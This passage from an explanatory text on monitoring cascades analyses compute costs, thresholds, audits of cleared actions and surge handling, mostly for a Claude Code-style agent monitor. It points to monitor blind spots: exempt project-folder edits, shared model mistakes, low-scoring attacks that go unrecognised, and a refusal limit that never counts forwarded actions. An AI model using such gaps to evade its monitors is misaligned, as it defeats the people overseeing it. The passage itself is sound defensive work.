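An extra stage can also use a lot of compute and add little. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (Iqbal, Asif and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that first examines a file without running it. If the result is unclear, the system runs the file in a sandbox and may then examine the computer's memory. The researchers also tried adding a small language model to review conflicting evidence, and the system used it for 31% of 12,439 files.

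| | Without the reviewer | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware caught | 88.3% | 93.6% |
| Harmless files flagged | 0.06% | 5.2% |
| F1 | 0.938 | 0.942 |
| Average cost, in the study's units | 6.65 | 14.07 |
| Average time per file | 0.11 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| Time exceeded by the slowest 5% | 0.22 seconds | 22.8 seconds |

The reviewer doubled the cost and increased F1 by only 0.004, and even that gain overstates its value. It caught 330 more ransomware files but raised 320 more false alarms, which roughly cancel out in a test where half of the files are ransomware. If one file in a thousand were ransomware, adding the reviewer would reduce the share of flags that are correct from about 58% to 2%.

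Moving the threshold would have worked better than adding the reviewer, and would have needed no extra compute. Without the reviewer, the system scored a random ransomware file above a random harmless one 99.89% of the time. With a ranking that good, a threshold that flags 5.2% of harmless files must catch at least 97% of the ransomware, compared with 93.6% for the reviewer. A developer should therefore check how accurate the existing scores are at a different threshold before adding another stage.

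The memory analysis was also a poor final stage. On its own it detected almost no ransomware, yet the system sent it the hardest 6% of files, which accounted for 432 of the 728 misses. Hard files will always produce more errors, but sending them to a stage that can't detect the harm uses more compute without improving accuracy.

### Choosing how much to send forward

The budget sets an upper limit on the share of actions that can go forward. If B is the budget per action, then:

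largest share = (B − c₁) / c₂

If the first stage uses 1 unit of compute per action, the second uses 20, and the average limit is 3 units per action, the first stage can send up to 10% of actions to the second. The developer then has to decide whether to send that many. In the table below, the third row shows the Claude Code figures. The other rows are estimates extrapolated from it, based on the assumptions that the first stage's scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory and that the second stage always confirms 89% of the first stage's catches.

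| Harmless actions sent forward | Harmful actions sent forward | Average cost | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | 1.2 | 63% |
| 4% | 87% | 1.8 | 77% |
| 8.5% | 93% | 2.7 | 83% |
| 20% | 98% | 5.0 | 87% |

Raising the share of actions sent to the second stage from 1% to 4% adds 14 points to the catch rate for 0.6 units of compute, while raising it from 8.5% to 20% adds 4 points for 2.3 units. The real gain from the second increase is probably even smaller, because the second stage may also miss harmful actions that the first stage rates as only slightly suspicious. At that point, it is likely better to use the compute to improve the first stage or deepen the second.

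Real detectors also catch fewer attacks when they can forward only a very small share of requests. When Kisielewicz and colleagues allowed up to 5% of harmless requests to be forwarded, Jev forwarded at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family. When they lowered the limit to 0.1%, Jev's rate fell to between 82% and 97%, and the rate for Clef, a similar model from Cloudflare, fell to between 68% and 91%.

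Kisielewicz and colleagues give a simple rule for finding which stage uses more compute. If the first stage forwards a share b of harmless traffic, the second stage uses more compute in total once each of its reviews takes more than 1/b times as much as a first-stage check. That threshold is 20 times at 5% and 1,000 times at 0.1%. In the Claude Code example, the threshold is about 12 times and a second-stage review takes 20 times as much compute as a first-stage check, so the second stage uses most of the compute, 1.7 of the 2.7 units. Halving the share forwarded would save 0.85 units, slightly less than the 1 unit saved if the first stage used no compute.

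An upper threshold like Gemini's, above which the first stage flags a case without sending it to the second, saves very little compute. Few actions score that high, and when harm is rare, many of those that do are still harmless. The threshold makes more sense as a way to act quickly, because the monitor can hold the action at once and then use the second stage to decide whether to release it.

### Auditing what the first stage cleared

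In normal use, a cascade produces plenty of evidence about the first stage's false alarms but none about its misses, because the second stage reviews only the cases that the first stage flags. Retraining the first stage only on the second stage's verdicts may make it steadily more lenient, since those verdicts identify its false alarms but not the harmful cases it cleared.

As with any ranking, a developer can estimate what the first stage misses by sending a random sample of the cleared actions to the second stage. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a month, the first stage clears 915,000 of them, and the cascade finds 90 harmful ones. The developer audits a random 1% of the cleared actions and finds one more harmful action. That suggests there are about 100 among all the cleared actions, so the cascade seems to have caught 90 of roughly 190. If each second-stage review uses 20 units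 of compute, the audit adds about 7% to the cascade's total compute.

A single finding, though, is compatible with anything from about 3 to 560 missed actions, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from 14% to 97%. The developer can narrow this range by pooling several months, or by sampling more heavily among actions that scored just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Some of the sample should still come from the lowest-scoring actions, because ModernBERT gave its lowest scores to most of the path traversal attacks it didn't recognise.

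An audit should also cover actions that the rules exempt from monitoring, such as edits inside Claude Code's project folder. It helps to use a different model as the auditor, because both stages of Claude Code's monitor run on Sonnet 4.6 and may make the same mistakes about what the user agreed to.

Checking the first stage with the planted harmful actions described earlier takes fewer resources. Recording each stage's results separately shows whether to fix a miss by lowering the first-stage threshold or improving the second stage.

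### Handling a surge

The share of actions sent forward to the second stage can jump even when the amount of harm stays the same. In Kisielewicz and colleagues' data, Jev sent forward no harmless requests from 11 of the 21 busiest websites, but it sent forward 88% of those from another site, whose software kept adding a stray pair of brackets to its requests. If the second stage can review ten cases a second, the system can handle 200 requests a second when 5% are sent forward, but only about 11 a second when 88% are.

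Backlogs build up quickly. If 15 cases a second arrive at a stage that can handle 10, 18,000 are waiting after an hour, and a new case has to wait 30 minutes. That wait alone would use up all the time in OpenAI's target for issuing an alert.

When a surge of cases arrives and the monitor reviews actions before they run, the safest response is to make the agent wait. If the monitor reviews actions afterwards, the developer can put the most urgent cases first, using the estimates of severity and preventable damage described earlier. Limiting how many reviews each session can use at once stops one faulty agent from delaying reviews for other sessions. Many cases in a surge are nearly identical, so a person who examines a few may be able to write a narrow rule for the rest.

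Claude Code's limit on refusals helps contain a stuck agent. If the agent reaches the limit when no user is present to ask, the process ends. But the limit counts only final refusals, not harmless actions that the first stage flags and the second stage allows. An agent can keep sending such actions to the second stage for as long as it runs. The developer therefore needs a separate alert for the share of actions sent there.

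Raising the first-stage threshold also clears a backlog, but it causes more misses. If the developer does this, the software should record which actions passed only because of the higher threshold, so that the second stage can review them once it has spare capacity.
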